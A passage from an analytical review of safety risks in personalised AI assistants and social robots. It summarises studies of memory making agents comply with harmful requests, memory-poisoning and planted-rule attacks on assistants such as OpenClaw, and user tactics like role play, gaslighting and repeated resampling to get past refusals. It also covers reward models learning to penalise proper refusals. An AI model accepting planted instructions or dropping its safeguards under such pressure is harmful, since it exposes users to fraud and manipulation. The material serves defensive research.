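The rate rose in all 25 combinations, by 4 to 22 percentage points. Guo and colleagues express this as a relative increase of 15.8% to 243.7%. The top figure is so high partly because DeepSeek-V3.2 started at only 9%.

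They suggest that Mem0 does less damage because it stores abstract summaries, while A-Mem and MemOS, the fifth framework, keep detailed episodes. Mem0 had the smallest increase with four of the five models, but A-Mem had the smallest with GPT-4o. The explanation is plausible but untested, because the frameworks also differ in many other ways.

There is better evidence that the subject of the memories matters. The researchers added harmless conversations about a single theme, such as money worries, loneliness or illness, to some users' histories. With GPT-4o and LDAgent, harmful answers increased mainly when the request related to the theme. For unrelated requests, the rate stayed about the same or fell. If longer input alone were weakening the refusals, the theme shouldn't have made this difference.

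Wording harmful requests to suit the user made an agent with memory even less safe. Guo and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as short sentences that fitted each user's life, 1,986 in all. Without memory, an agent built on Qwen3-235B handled them about as well as the originals, but with memory it complied far more often. The largest increase was for Deborah, an invented user who had lost people close to her and relied on the assistant emotionally. The rate was lowest for Evan, whose conversations were mostly about daily routines. Ten invented users are too few to draw many conclusions about bereaved people in general, but a companion robot may well have users like Deborah.

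The researchers also examined Qwen3-8B's internal representations of requests. Without memories, the representation of a harmful request lay close to those of other harmful requests. Adding memories moved it towards those of harmless ones. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because adding a few ordinary sentences might shift the representation of any request, whatever the model has inferred about the user's purpose.

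In one simple remedy, the agent first looks for memories that could make the request seem justified, then reminds itself not to use personal information as an excuse. With GPT-4o-mini, this cut harmful answers from 28.7% to 19.6% for MemOS, from 28.5% to 19.4% for MemU and from 29.7% to 24.1% for A-Mem. Personalisation hardly suffered with MemOS or MemU, but A-Mem's score for answering questions about past conversations fell by about a fifth.

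Guo and colleagues conclude that intent legitimation is a major cause of the lost safety. However, the reminder they used to counter it may also have made the model more cautious in general, since the agents with MemOS and MemU ended up safer than GPT-4o-mini with no memory (23.1%).

PS-Bench used single text requests, agents that couldn't operate tools, and models well behind the best of late 2026. A robot could have a similar weakness if a language model chooses its actions, but the study didn't test any robots.

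### False memories in deployed assistants

PS-Bench used true memories, but an attacker can aim for the same effect with false ones, as *Beyond Similarity* (2026) describes. The attacker mentions an innocent-sounding job, hobby or project in ordinary conversation and later makes a harmful request that seems to be part of it, so no single message needs to look suspicious.

Memory poisoning means planting false or hostile entries in an agent's memory. Attackers can do this without talking to the agent, because many agents also read web pages, emails and documents. Companies have already tried it on commercial assistants. In 60 days of monitoring links in emails, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different attempts by 31 companies, often through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a request for a summary and an added instruction to remember the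 company as a trusted source. Some of the companies offered health or financial advice.

Microsoft counted attempts, and their success varied between assistants and over time. All the attempts came from legitimate businesses seeking publicity. Users can usually find and delete such an entry in their assistant's memory settings, if they think to look.

*AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports attempts to plant a lasting entry in the main memory file of OpenClaw, agent software that can operate a person's computer and keeps its instructions and memories in text files. In 30 attempts per model, the success rate was 53% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 63% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 70% with GPT-5.4 and 73% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The agents mostly still did their assigned work, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything. In one of the other agent programs tested, the attempts succeeded only 10% to 20% of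 the time with the same four models, so the software around a model can matter more than the choice of model.

These figures count entries written to the memory file, but not their effect on later behaviour. In a case study in *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), an attacker got OpenClaw to add an invented rule to its memory, and the rule continued to control the agent's behaviour in later sessions. The change was hard to trace because the message that planted the rule was gone by then. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) treats such planted rules as a distinct form of memory poisoning.

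One defence is to keep text from outside sources out of the memory that an agent treats as authoritative. *ZoneClaw* (2026) tests this in OpenClaw. The defence depends on telling outside text apart from the user's own words.

### Telling a change of mind from a planted one

Suppose an agent has recorded that a user likes detailed technical explanations. Six weeks later it reads a sentence saying that the user now wants short summaries without code. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) lists four possible explanations. The user may have moved into management, may want brevity only in certain meetings, or may be being sarcastic about a long answer, or an attacker may have planted the sentence in a document. Believing every such sentence would make the agent easy to manipulate, but it has to believe some of them to keep adapting to its user.

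Simple filters look at how recently the agent saw evidence for the old preference, or at the channel through which the new claim arrived. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on any rule that uses only these two clues:

A + R ≥ 1 − D

A is the share of planted claims that the rule accepts, and R is the share of genuine changes that it rejects. D measures how much the two kinds of claim differ in the information the rule uses, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. In 480 matched pairs of genuine and planted claims, D was about 0.34, so A and R had to add up to at least 66%. A filter that accepted only what came through the user's own channel let in 20.8% of the planted claims and rejected 45.6% of the genuine changes. Its total of 66.4% is about the minimum, so making the filter stricter or more lenient would lower one error rate only by raising the other.

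The CAPTURE system uses the whole conversation history. A small language model first extracts any claim about the user's preferences. A second network, the gate, then chooses one of six actions: keep the old belief, add a new one, limit the old one to certain situations, replace it, quarantine the claim, or ask the user. The gate asks when it is too uncertain to choose, up to about once in 12 turns. A quarantined claim can't affect any answer, and the system drops it after about 14 days unless further evidence supports it.

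The system's confidence in the beliefs it accepts also fades at different speeds. After t days without new support, confidence in a belief shrinks by a factor of e^(−γt), where γ is 0.01 for stable traits, 0.1 for preferences tied to a situation and 0.5 for passing goals. After nine such days, a stable trait keeps 91% of its original confidence, a situational preference 41% and a passing goal 1%. The system needs repeated evidence to replace a stable belief, so a single sentence can't change what it believes about the user's stable traits.

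The researchers tested CAPTURE on 480 synthetic conversations with 96 simulated users. They compared it with a system that trusts recent statements, one called StateMem that replaces old claims with new ones, the channel filter, and a standard neural network trained on the same labels as CAPTURE:

| System | Planted claims that changed an answer | Genuine changes followed | Jokes, typos and weak hints wrongly stored |
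|---|---|---|---|
| Trust recent statements | 51.6% | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| StateMem | 34.8% | 81.5% | 24.1% |
| Channel filter | 20.0% | 74.1% | 19.6% |
| Standard network, same labels | 15.9% | 82.1% | 12.4% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% | 8.9% |

CAPTURE has the best balance, but the standard network comes close. Most of the improvement therefore comes from training on labelled examples of genuine and planted changes rather than from CAPTURE's design.

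The channel filter did better than CAPTURE when the planted claim came from a source the agent had no reason to trust, such as a retrieved document. It let through 4.8% of these attacks, compared with 7.0% for CAPTURE. It did worse when the user had unknowingly pasted the attacker's text into the conversation, letting through 43.6% of attacks compared with 17.5% for CAPTURE.

Attacks in pasted text are hard to detect because the claim arrives through the user's channel and can match, word for word, what the user would write after a real change of mind. If the attacker also picks a plausible moment, D approaches zero for the simple filters, and they can do no better than chance. CAPTURE can still use the user's history, but that can be misleading too. About a fifth of the attacks that succeeded against it repeatedly asserted a small change, which looks much like a gradual shift in preference.

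Hossain and colleagues also simulated an attacker who had a copy of CAPTURE's gate and could test different wordings on it. CAPTURE's failure rate rose from 11.5% to 24.7%. This was slightly above the channel filter's 22.1%, but the difference between the two systems could easily be chance. CAPTURE failed against 18.3% of 240 attacks written by 12 outside testers who hadn't seen the system, and the filter failed against 26.3%.

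Asking the user can overcome the limit because the answer is new information. But the analysis assumes that an attacker can't impersonate the user or tamper with the answer. That assumption is reasonable when the user is logged in to a private account, but much less so when anyone in the room can talk to the robot.

### A household rule that someone cancels

A hypothetical household robot must get a resident's approval before it opens the front door to a visitor. Its microphone picks up the words, "You don't need to check before opening the door any more." The speaker could be the owner, who now has a carer coming every day, a guest who keeps going out to the car, or an intruder who wants to get in later. In all three cases the robot receives the same words through the same microphone, so neither shows who spoke.

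Voice recognition would help with the guest more than with the intruder. Suppose that 70% of such remarks come from owners, 28% from guests and 2% from intruders. The recogniser accepts the owner's voice 95% of the time and a guest's 5% of the time, but an intruder with a recording of the owner gets past it half the time. After a match, the probabilities are:

- Owner: 0.70 × 0.95 / 0.689 = 96.5%
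- Guest: 0.28 × 0.05 / 0.689 = 2.0%
- Intruder: 0.02 × 0.50 / 0.689 = 1.5%

The total, 0.689, is the share of such remarks that pass the recogniser. A match nearly rules out the guest as the speaker, but it lowers the chance of an intruder only from 2% to 1.5%.

The robot could also check whether the owner is at home and whether something in the household's routine, such as the new carer, explains the change. Someone who has watched the house could fake some of these signs. Asking "Are you sure?" aloud would achieve little, because the same person would answer. A reply from the owner's phone is better evidence, since an intruder would need the phone as well as the recording. Until the owner replies, the robot can treat the remark as CAPTURE treats a quarantined claim and keep checking visitors, who would have to wait briefly.

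Even if the owner did say it, the robot would still need to work out what the permission covers. The owner may have meant only the carer, or only that afternoon. Liang and colleagues suggest a note should record who gave a permission, for which task and on what occasion. This should help, but the results with full transcripts suggest an agent can have all those details and still apply the permission too widely.

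A resident should be able to change the door rule, but not a force limit in the motor controller. CAPTURE also keeps its own safety threshold where nothing in memory can alter it. Removing that threshold raised the success rate of attacks on the system's safety from 8% to 23%.

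## How people press a robot to break its principles

People can get a robot to drop a rule by arguing with it, without retraining it or tampering with its memory. Abbo, Desideri and colleagues (2025), in *Can you be my mum?*, asked 21 university students to talk a Misty II, a tabletop social robot, into breaking an ethical principle. The students believed the robot ran on a large language model, but a researcher was operating it and its lines were scripted.

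### Three principles and 189 attempts

The principles came from a code of ethics that Riek and Howard wrote for people who design robots. Each had its own scenario:

- **Attachment:** designers should allow for people's tendency to grow attached to robots. The student imagined being confined to a college room during the pandemic with only the robot for company, and tried to make it say "I love you".
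- **Freedom:** a robot should respect human frailty. The robot was a marathon coach, the student didn't feel like training, and the aim was to make the robot force them.
- **Empathy:** a robot should respect people's emotional needs. The student had just sung badly and tried to make the robot say so.

Every student made three attempts in each scenario, for a total of 189 responses. The robot always refused the first two attempts. After the third, it gave in or refused at random, regardless of what the student had said.

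One of the researchers sorted the responses, 63 for each scenario, into five themes. A response could belong to more than one theme. The scenario counts below are calculated from the percentages Abbo and colleagues published.

| Theme | What the students did | Attachment | Freedom | Empathy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Gave explanations or context, or raised the stakes | 32 | 52 | 44 | 128 |
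| Gaslighting | Asserted falsehoods, or contradicted or insulted the robot | 3 | 10 | 40 | 53 |
| Emotion | Appealed to pity or affection, or made threats | 34 | 3 | 2 | 39 |
| Role play | Put the request inside a fiction | 31 | 0 | 3 | 34 |
| Bargaining | Offered a compromise or shared benefit | 4 | 12 | 0 | 16 |

Students used reason alone in about a third of the responses, and the most common mixture was reason with gaslighting (14%). Three responses included threats against the robot. Tactics depended heavily on what the student wanted. Emotion and role play were common when the student wanted a declaration of love and rare otherwise, while the bad singers mostly argued with the robot or insulted it.

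None of the students had experience manipulating language models, so these are tactics ordinary people come up with unaided. But the researchers had told them to break the rule, so the study can't show how often people would try this at home. It also can't show whether a real model would have yielded, because no model was involved. Abbo and colleagues suggest trying the students' sentences on real models. In Jiang and colleagues' debates, GPT-4o often shifted its position after similar appeals, which suggests that some of these tactics would work. But those debates were about matters of opinion, and a model may be harder to talk out of an ethical rule.

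The singing scenario also shows how hard it can be to tell an attack from a preference. One student asked for the harsh feedback a professional coach would give. That broke the experiment's rule, but it's a reasonable thing to ask of a coach, and a robot that praised every bad performance would be sycophantic. A personalised robot has to let users change some of its manners but not its ethical constraints, and this study classed both as principles.

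### What users do after a real refusal

Chat logs show what people do when nobody has told them to break a rule. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, analysed two public collections of conversations with language models. Users were most persistent in a sample of GPT-3.5-turbo conversations chosen to include many risky requests. In that sample, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the request. Tricks for getting past the model's safety training appeared in 17.3% of these messages, compared with 4.6% after the model had complied.

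Many of these users didn't argue. In the same sample, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message made the model answer again, and it often then produced what it had just refused. This works because a model's replies are partly random. In a hypothetical case where a model complies 5% of the time, someone who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of success (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Empty messages made up at most 5.5% of the follow-ups in every other sample, so this habit was specific to one group of users. The platforms also attracted enthusiasts and testers. Still, the owner of a household robot can repeat a request as often as they like, so a rule that holds 95% of the time won't stop a determined owner.

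### How people judge a robot that refuses

A robot's response to an unethical remark or command can also make matters better or worse. In the doctoral dissertation *Social Robot Interaction Design to Mitigate Risk in Sensitive and Adverse Contexts*, Mott (2024) first asked 40 people online whether robots should intervene at all. The participants imagined they were designing the behaviour of robots on a mixed team. They watched a man make a sexist remark to Pepper, a humanoid robot, and compared possible replies, from an apology to a personal attack.

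Most agreed that a good reply should teach the speaker something. They disliked the apology because it shifted the blame onto the target and implied to women in the room that the remark was acceptable. But some thought everyone on a team had a duty to speak up, while others thought the duty belonged to leaders. One man thought everybody should point out problems except a robot somebody had paid for, saying "you wouldn't want that robot to challenge your thoughts and beliefs".

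Mott then tested specific refusals with 31 people in person and 200 online. In the test scenario, Sam and Riley are building a circuit with a robot's help. While Sam is out of the room, Riley asks the robot to tamper with Sam's pay code, cheat on the task, agree that Sam is incompetent, or help with a harmless prank. The in-person participants played Riley, and the online participants watched videos. Both groups rated four of the robot's replies on seven-point scales, and the table gives the averages across all four requests.

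| Robot's reply | Likely to be effective (in person / online) | Appropriate (in person / online) |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt: the request is wrong and unacceptable | 5.32 / 5.17 | 5.11 / 5.77 |
| Formal: an apology and a reminder of its duty | 5.00 / 5.13 | 5.85 / 6.15 |
| Familiar: a teasing remark to a "friend" | 4.12 / 4.62 | 4.62 / 5.25 |
| Vague: surprise that anyone would ask | 3.65 / 4.05 | 4.62 / 5.15 |

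The two direct replies were rated more effective and more appropriate. Mott reports the strength of the evidence as Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit models with and without an effect. The in-person ratings of effectiveness were about 27 million times more likely under models in which the type of reply mattered, and those of appropriateness were about 263,000 times more likely.

Mott recommends that robots be blunt about material harm, such as theft of pay, and formal about social offences, but avoid teasing and hints altogether. People often soften a refusal by joking or being vague, and Mott had expected the best reply to follow human politeness, with gentler wording for milder offences. The ratings of how well each reply matched the offence didn't support this.

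These ratings estimate how effective a reply would be. Nobody measured whether a real Riley would have given up, and the participants did not themselves want to cheat Sam. Several wanted to push further and asked whether the robot would "switch or submit" if Riley kept insisting. One proposed swapping seats and names with a partner to see if the robot noticed.

Other participants were more worried about the robot than about Riley. To recognise misconduct, a robot has to watch people, and it may keep a record of what they did. These participants wanted to know who would see that record and whether the robot could dock someone's pay. Mott concludes that these risks may sometimes outweigh the benefit of even a well-judged reply. In a classroom, for example, it may be better to leave the rebuke to the teacher.

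### When the robot asks a question instead

Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, studied a robot that responds to a command with a question instead of refusing or complying. Robot software often asks for clarification as soon as a command is ambiguous, before any moral reasoning takes place. A robot told to punch Sean might ask which Sean. The question implies that the robot would punch him, even if it has no intention of punching anyone.

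In one experiment, 58 people in the United States watched videos of a Pepper robot in a laboratory with two computers. They first rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock one over, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible), and the average was around 2. Half of them then watched a man tell the robot to inspect "the computer", and the other half watched him tell it to knock the computer over. In both videos, the robot asked whether he meant the one on the left or the right. Everyone then rated the act again.

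The robot hadn't touched anything, but the ratings rose more in the group that had seen the destructive command, by about one standard deviation (95% credible interval 0.49 to 1.60), a large effect. Participants' estimates of what the robot thought permissible changed by about the same amount.

It's less certain that the robot's question caused the change. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the control group never heard anyone order the robot to knock over a computer, so the man's command alone might have made the act seem more acceptable. A third group that heard the same command followed by a refusal would have helped separate the two explanations. Viewers may also have inferred that the computers weren't valuable. The ratings came straight after a ten-second video, so they don't show whether the effect lasts or changes what people do.

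If a learning robot's reply does matter, its effects could build up. A user who comes to think less of a rule may be more annoyed the next time the robot applies it, and the robot may learn from that annoyance.

### Displeasure as a training signal

People often dislike being refused, even when the reason is innocent. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were less satisfied when an AI declined to answer than when it made something up. People may dislike ethical refusals too. Kireyev cites an analysis by Pasch of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, in which ethical refusals cut a model's chance of winning a comparison from 36% to 8%.

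Kireyev's own study measured users' behaviour instead of their votes. Models sometimes refuse one prompt but answer a nearly identical one, so the study compared how often users sent another message after each. In seven of the 13 samples with precise enough data, a refusal made another message 3 to 17 percentage points less likely. It had no clear effect in the other six. The drop was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and smaller for two later versions.

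A system that treats complaints about its refusals as negative feedback would learn to refuse less. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this process by training a reward model on about 186,000 reactions from real chatbot users. About 572 of these reactions, or 0.3%, were complaints about justified refusals. When the researchers corrected the labels on these complaints, the reward model preferred the proper refusal to a harmful answer in 90.4% of test cases. Without the correction, it did so in 28.5%.

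The correction made the reward model favour refusals too much. On harmless requests, it preferred the helpful answer 72% of the time with the correction and 97% without it. The result also looks fragile, because leaving out a different set of examples, which the researchers had added to capture unspoken approval, lowered the score for proper refusals to 68.3%.

Han and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model on users' heart emojis and used it to train a chatbot. The reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals, and filtering its training data barely helped. One likely reason is that the problem lay in missing hearts, which a filter can't find as it could angry messages. The team relied on a separate safety reward to counter the problem, but the chatbot's safety score still fell when hearts were given any weight in training. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight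 earned 28% more of them than the baseline.

However, Liu and colleagues found that refusals were about equally common before negative feedback, positive feedback and randomly chosen messages. Most complaints in ordinary chat logs are about poor answers. This makes it less likely that a robot learning from feedback will stop refusing requests altogether, but Peng and colleagues' result suggests that a few hundred complaints can matter if they all concern the same kind of reply.

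The following example is an inference, because no study cited here has trained a social robot on people's displeasure at its refusals. A lonely owner asks a companion robot to say that it loves them. The robot declines, as its designers wanted, and the owner looks hurt. If the robot learns from facial expressions, as Cui and colleagues' taxi did, it would treat the refusal as a mistake.

Pressing the robot could speed up this learning, whether or not the owner intends to teach it anything, because feedback has little effect on a reply that the robot almost never gives. If a sad story raises the chance that the robot gives in from 1% to 30%, p(1 − p) in the two-reply model of feedback poisoning rises from about 0.01 to 0.21. The owner's pleasure or disappointment then has about 21 times as much effect. How far this learning would carry over to plain requests depends on how the robot generalises.

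Developers could reduce the displeasure without weakening the rule by changing how the robot refuses. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with occasional refusals from 1.23 to 1.91, though people still preferred the invented answers. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that how a chatbot refused affected people's judgements of it far more than why they had asked. For a robot, Mott's formal reply with a reason added would be a sensible place to start.

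## Misuse scenarios for social robots

Several groups of researchers have published lists of ways people could use robots for fraud, spying or intimidation. Most of the lists cover robots in general, whether or not they learn from their users. Many of the crimes would need little more than a camera and a stolen password, but others would only be possible with a robot that adapts to people.

### How researchers compiled the lists

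Two of the broadest lists come from a project linked to the Dawes Centre for Future Crime at University College London. *Social Robots and Future Crime* reviews academic and non-academic writing from every discipline for crimes that social robots might make possible or easier. It identifies 18 threats and 17 countermeasures in 388 articles. The threats range from fraud and trespassing to espionage, and include abuse of the robots themselves.

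The researchers then turned to a panel of experts. The British technology trade association techUK invited its members to a two-day meeting planned for December 2024, where people from universities, government, industry, law enforcement and civil society would discuss the findings of the literature review and add their own. *Anticipating Crime and Security Risks Enabled by Social Robots* reports the outcome of the two-day exercise. Its 21 participants identified 21 threats and ranked them by how severe they expected the risk to be. Three kinds of threat came out on top:

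- using a robot's social features for fraud and social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up information or doing something for the attacker
- using robots to spread hate, extremism or disinformation
- using robots for harassment, stalking or coercive control, a pattern of domination that usually targets a partner or relative

Neither number is good evidence of how common these crimes are or will be. The 388 articles show that many people have thought about the dangers, but an article that imagines a crime counts as much as one that documents it. The panel ranked the threats without giving any of them a probability, and another 21 people might have ranked them differently. The organisers also planned for the panel to discuss the literature review, so any agreement between the two lists isn't independent confirmation. They told techUK's members that they needn't prepare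 or be experts in every area, which is a good way to collect ideas but a weaker basis for estimating risk.

The Dawes Centre had run a similar exercise on artificial intelligence in general. *AI enabled future crime* (Greatrix, 2020) describes how experts from universities, companies, the police, government and state security agencies ranked 20 crimes and put fake audio and video first. Deception therefore ranked high in both exercises, although only the later one was about robots.

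*A Systematic Review on Social Robots in Public Spaces* (Oruma, Sánchez-Gordón and colleagues, 2022) reviews empirical research on threats to and from robots in places such as shopping malls, hospitals and museums. A search of five databases returned 1,469 studies, of which only 21 met the review's criteria. The review sorts the threats into four categories: cybersecurity, social, physical and public space.

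According to the review, a robot in a public place is an easy target. It often works with little or no supervision, so anyone can touch, damage or take it. It moves slowly or stands still, which makes it easier to study and its sensors easier to blind or jam. Because its battery and body are small, it usually sends most of its data over a wireless link for processing elsewhere, and an attacker can target that link instead of the robot.

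### Attacks on a robot and attacks through it

Oruma and colleagues distinguish threats that the surroundings pose to a robot, such as theft, from threats that a robot poses to its surroundings, such as damage to property or people's privacy. Colledanchise (2021), in *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots*, divides threats in much the same way but adds accidents, in which someone causes dangerous behaviour without realising it. Colledanchise expects accidents to be the most common of the three, because robots will have more inexperienced or careless users than attackers.

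The paper focuses on attacks that leave the robot's hardware and software intact. In one example, a household robot is bringing medicine home from a pharmacy when thieves block its path with cardboard boxes. Each time the robot plans a new route, the thieves move the boxes, until it turns into an alley where they can steal it undisturbed. The robot works as designed throughout, so there is no obvious software fault to detect.

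In another example, an arsonist replaces a building's fire extinguishers with printed pictures of them, so that a security robot on patrol notices nothing missing. Colledanchise tested a printout on a commercial image-recognition service, which labelled it a fire extinguisher with a score of 94%. In a third example, which needs no contact with a robot, a criminal orders 1,000 pizzas from 50 automated pizzerias for homes near a hospital, and the deliveries hold up the ambulances.

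These attacks exploit how a robot sees, plans or takes orders. Only one of Colledanchise's examples exploits how it learns. In that example, a nurse teaching a new care-home robot to lift patients deliberately shows it a movement that hurts them. The robot cannot recognise the bad intention, so it copies the movement. Colledanchise argues that this is realistic by citing a finding that nurses commit 86% of the murders carried out by healthcare professionals. The example is technically plausible, but the statistic does little to support it because it doesn't show how often such murders happen or whether a murderer would choose to train a robot.

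A more recent paper, *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026), considers robots that can follow open-ended instructions across many tasks, from cooking to repairs. It distinguishes people who misuse a robot's intended abilities from people who attack the system itself. A misuser gives the robot an instruction that it should refuse. An attacker might poison the training data, intercept the robot's connection to the cloud, or edit a warning sign out of its camera images so that it enters a dangerous area.

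Sinha and colleagues point out that people can misuse a robot without malice. Some users make a mildly unsafe request to see whether the robot will comply. Others discover unsafe behaviour through creative instructions that the designers didn't anticipate, and a few plan to cause specific damage. Each new skill gives all of these users more ways to misuse the robot. For example, if a robot that could only talk learns to cook, it can mishandle a hot pan as well as insult someone.

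Distinguishing misuse from security attacks is useful because they need different defences. Encryption can stop an outsider from intercepting a robot's camera feed, but it can't stop a logged-in owner from asking the robot to frighten a neighbour. Feedback poisoning involves both problems, because the attacker corrupts the system through the robot's intended ability to learn from its users. The nurse's lesson is similar. A company that assigned misuse to one team and security to another could easily end up with neither checking what its robots learned.

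### Robots as social engineers

The panel's first group of threats has the most experimental support. *Robot Social Engineering* (Postnikoff, 2020), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, starts from the methods of human con artists. To get into a locked office, a thief might pretend to be a new employee who is late for work and has forgotten the key. The lie works because the person at the door feels sympathy and sees no reason to be suspicious. Experiments have found that robots can also draw on people's empathy, trust, respect for authority and tendency to conform.

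Postnikoff calls it robot social engineering when a robot uses such social skills to manipulate people towards some goal. The robot doesn't need a goal of its own, since an outsider may have taken control of it. Postnikoff argues that these attacks have already happened, and gives four kinds of example:

- getting information out of people in conversation
- following someone into a secure location
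- persuading people to continue working after they have protested
- directing people to do questionable things

Postnikoff took the examples from earlier studies of how people interact with robots and reinterpreted them as attacks. They are good evidence that people sometimes comply with a robot when they shouldn't, but they don't show that criminals have used robots in this way. Postnikoff lists further information gathering and sales among future attacks.

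In *Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate*, Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues at Ghent University and the security company Kaspersky used a proof of concept to examine what a social robot could get people to do once an attacker controlled it. According to Global Security Mag's *Social exposure*, the research involved around 50 participants, and in one part the team placed the robot near the secure entrance of a mixed-use building to try to get into off-limits areas. Tony Belpaeme, one of the researchers, told Verdict that people tend to overlook the risk, "assuming that the robot is benevolent and trustworthy".

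The tests assumed that someone had already hacked the robot, so they did not measure how hard that would be. They suggest that a robot can gain a stranger's trust without knowing anything about them. Belpaeme also said that robots generally become more persuasive as they become more human-like, which is a matter of design rather than personalisation.

### Europol's scenarios for 2035

On 8 December 2025, the Innovation Lab of Europol, the European Union's police agency, released the most widely reported forecast. It covers drones and driverless vehicles as well as robots that work among people. *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems* (Riehle, 2026) summarises the forecast.

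Europol imagines a 2035 in which intelligent machines are common in homes, hospitals, shops and schools. Hart's *Europol imagines robot crime waves in 2035* describes scenarios in which criminals hijack care robots to spy on families, collect sensitive information, manipulate victims or groom children. In other scenarios, terrorists attack with swarms of drones, and people who have lost their jobs to automation riot and smash robots. Van der Hoeven's *Europol Warns* reports that Europol is particularly concerned about care for older people, education and childcare, because robots there would work closely with vulnerable people and handle a lot of personal data. Europol attributes the danger to poor safeguards and oversight rather than to robotics itself.

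Europol also expects robots to complicate investigations. The police already find it difficult to establish responsibility for crashes involving driverless cars, and Europol's researchers think it will become harder to tell intentional from accidental behaviour. Personalisation would add to this difficulty. Suppose a care robot stops reminding a man to take his tablets. A hacker may have changed its schedule, a relative may have told it to stop, or it may have learned from the man's annoyed expression that he disliked the reminders. An investigator would need a record of what the robot had learned, when and from whom. That record may not exist if what the robot learned is spread across the parameters of a neural network.

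Europol presents these scenarios as foresight, not as a prediction. Its firmest evidence concerns machines other than social robots. According to Riehle's summary, Europol regards 2022 as the turning point at which organised crime began to use unmanned systems in every domain, and Hart mentions smugglers who use drones to reach prisons. Smugglers value drones for their range and what they can carry. Nobody has to trust a drone or talk to it, so smugglers' use of drones is weak evidence about whether fraudsters will adopt social robots.

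Two roboticists who spoke to Hart were cautious about the forecast. Martim Brandão of King's College London thought it plausible that hacked care or home robots could be used for surveillance and blackmail, and said similar incidents had already happened. But he knew of no evidence for some of the more dramatic scenarios, such as terrorist attacks with scavenged drones. Giovanni Luca Masala of the University of Kent agreed that criminals would use any new technology, but said the number of robots by 2035 would depend partly on cost, the market and the ability to mass-produce them.

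### When personalisation matters

One way to tell how much personalisation contributes to a crime is to imagine the same robot with no user model, personal memory or ability to learn from feedback, but with a working camera, speech, movement and internet connection. Personalisation is necessary if the crime becomes impossible, helpful if the crime only becomes slower or less likely to succeed, and irrelevant if nothing changes.

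The table shows the results of this test for the main scenarios, starting with the panel's three highest-risk groups. The attackers and victims are typical examples, and the judgements about personalisation are inferences from how each crime would work.

| Misuse | Attacker → victim | What the robot provides | Personalisation | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and social engineering | Fraudster → user | Conversation, people's trust | Helpful | Experiments on trust and obedience |
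| Spreading hate or disinformation | Extremist group → users | Speech, daily contact | Helpful | Forecasts |
| Harassment, stalking or coercive control | Partner or stranger → resident | Camera, speech, remote access | Helpful | Forecasts |
| Live spying | Hacker → household | Camera, microphone, movement | Irrelevant | A robot vacuum's recording in 2020 |
| Getting into a locked building | Thief → employer | A harmless appearance | Irrelevant | Experiments |
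| Diverting and stealing a robot | Thieves → owner | Predictable route planning | Irrelevant | Demonstration with obstacles |
| Delivering a bomb | Terrorist → people nearby | Access, carrying capacity | Irrelevant | Forecasts |
| Vandalism | Passers-by → owner | A body in a public place | Irrelevant | Recorded attacks |
| Teaching a harmful movement | Carer → patients | Learning from demonstrations | User model irrelevant, learning necessary | Poisoned recordings on a real robot arm |
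| Planting a false memory | Intruder or company → user | Personal memory | Necessary | Real attempts on software assistants |

Personalisation isn't necessary for any of the three highest-risk groups, but it could make all of them worse. The clearest case is fraud. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fraudster controls the robots in 1,000 homes. If every robot asks its owner to confirm their bank details and 1% comply, the fraudster gets ten victims. The other 990 people have heard a suspicious request and may report it. Now suppose the fraudster learns from the user models that 100 of the owners are waiting for a hospital appointment, and has the robots ask only them for an appointment fee. If 5% pay, there are five victims and 95 possible witnesses, which is 19 witnesses per victim instead of 99. The fraudster earns less from one round but has a better chance of staying unnoticed long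 enough for another.

The advantage in this example comes from knowing what to say and to whom. There is less reason to think personalisation makes the robot much more persuasive in general. In Jiang and colleagues' debates, the personalised chatbot was barely better at changing people's opinions than the standard one. But paying a false hospital fee doesn't involve changing an opinion, so this result is only a rough guide.

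Disinformation, by contrast, needs no private facts. A hacker could make every robot in a care home read out the same false story about an election. A user model would help the hacker choose stories each resident was likely to believe. A personalised robot could also reinforce extreme views without a hacker, if it learned to agree with them as Williams and colleagues' model did. Because no criminal is involved, a list of crimes would probably omit this case.

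A robot's mobility may matter more for spying than anything it has learned. *Is it always watching?* (2025), a study of what people in the United States fear from robots in the home, notes that social robots move around more than other connected devices, and so pose extra risks of eavesdropping or tampering with household objects. Neither requires the robot to have a model of its user. The participants' concerns varied widely with the robot's purpose, and included threats to their physical, mental and social privacy.

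A spy could use a robot's user model to learn what a household has done or predict what it will do. A burglar with access to the robot's camera might have to watch for weeks to learn when a house is empty, but could find out in a minute if the robot has stored the household's habits. Deleting the video would not help, because the habits would still be in the user model. A stalker or controlling partner could also use this record, although someone with the account password can already watch and speak through the robot without it.

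Attacks that change what a robot has learned about its user depend on personalisation. For example, an intruder might tell a household robot that it no longer needs to check before opening the door. This can only work later if the robot stores the instruction. Without personal memory, the intruder would have to repeat it at the door, where the owner might hear.

A nurse could teach a robot to lift patients painfully even if the robot doesn't adapt to individuals. The robot could then hurt every patient in the same way without identifying them. A false memory usually harms one household, but a bad movement could spread to other care homes if the company retrains a shared model on demonstrations from all its customers.

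### What has already happened

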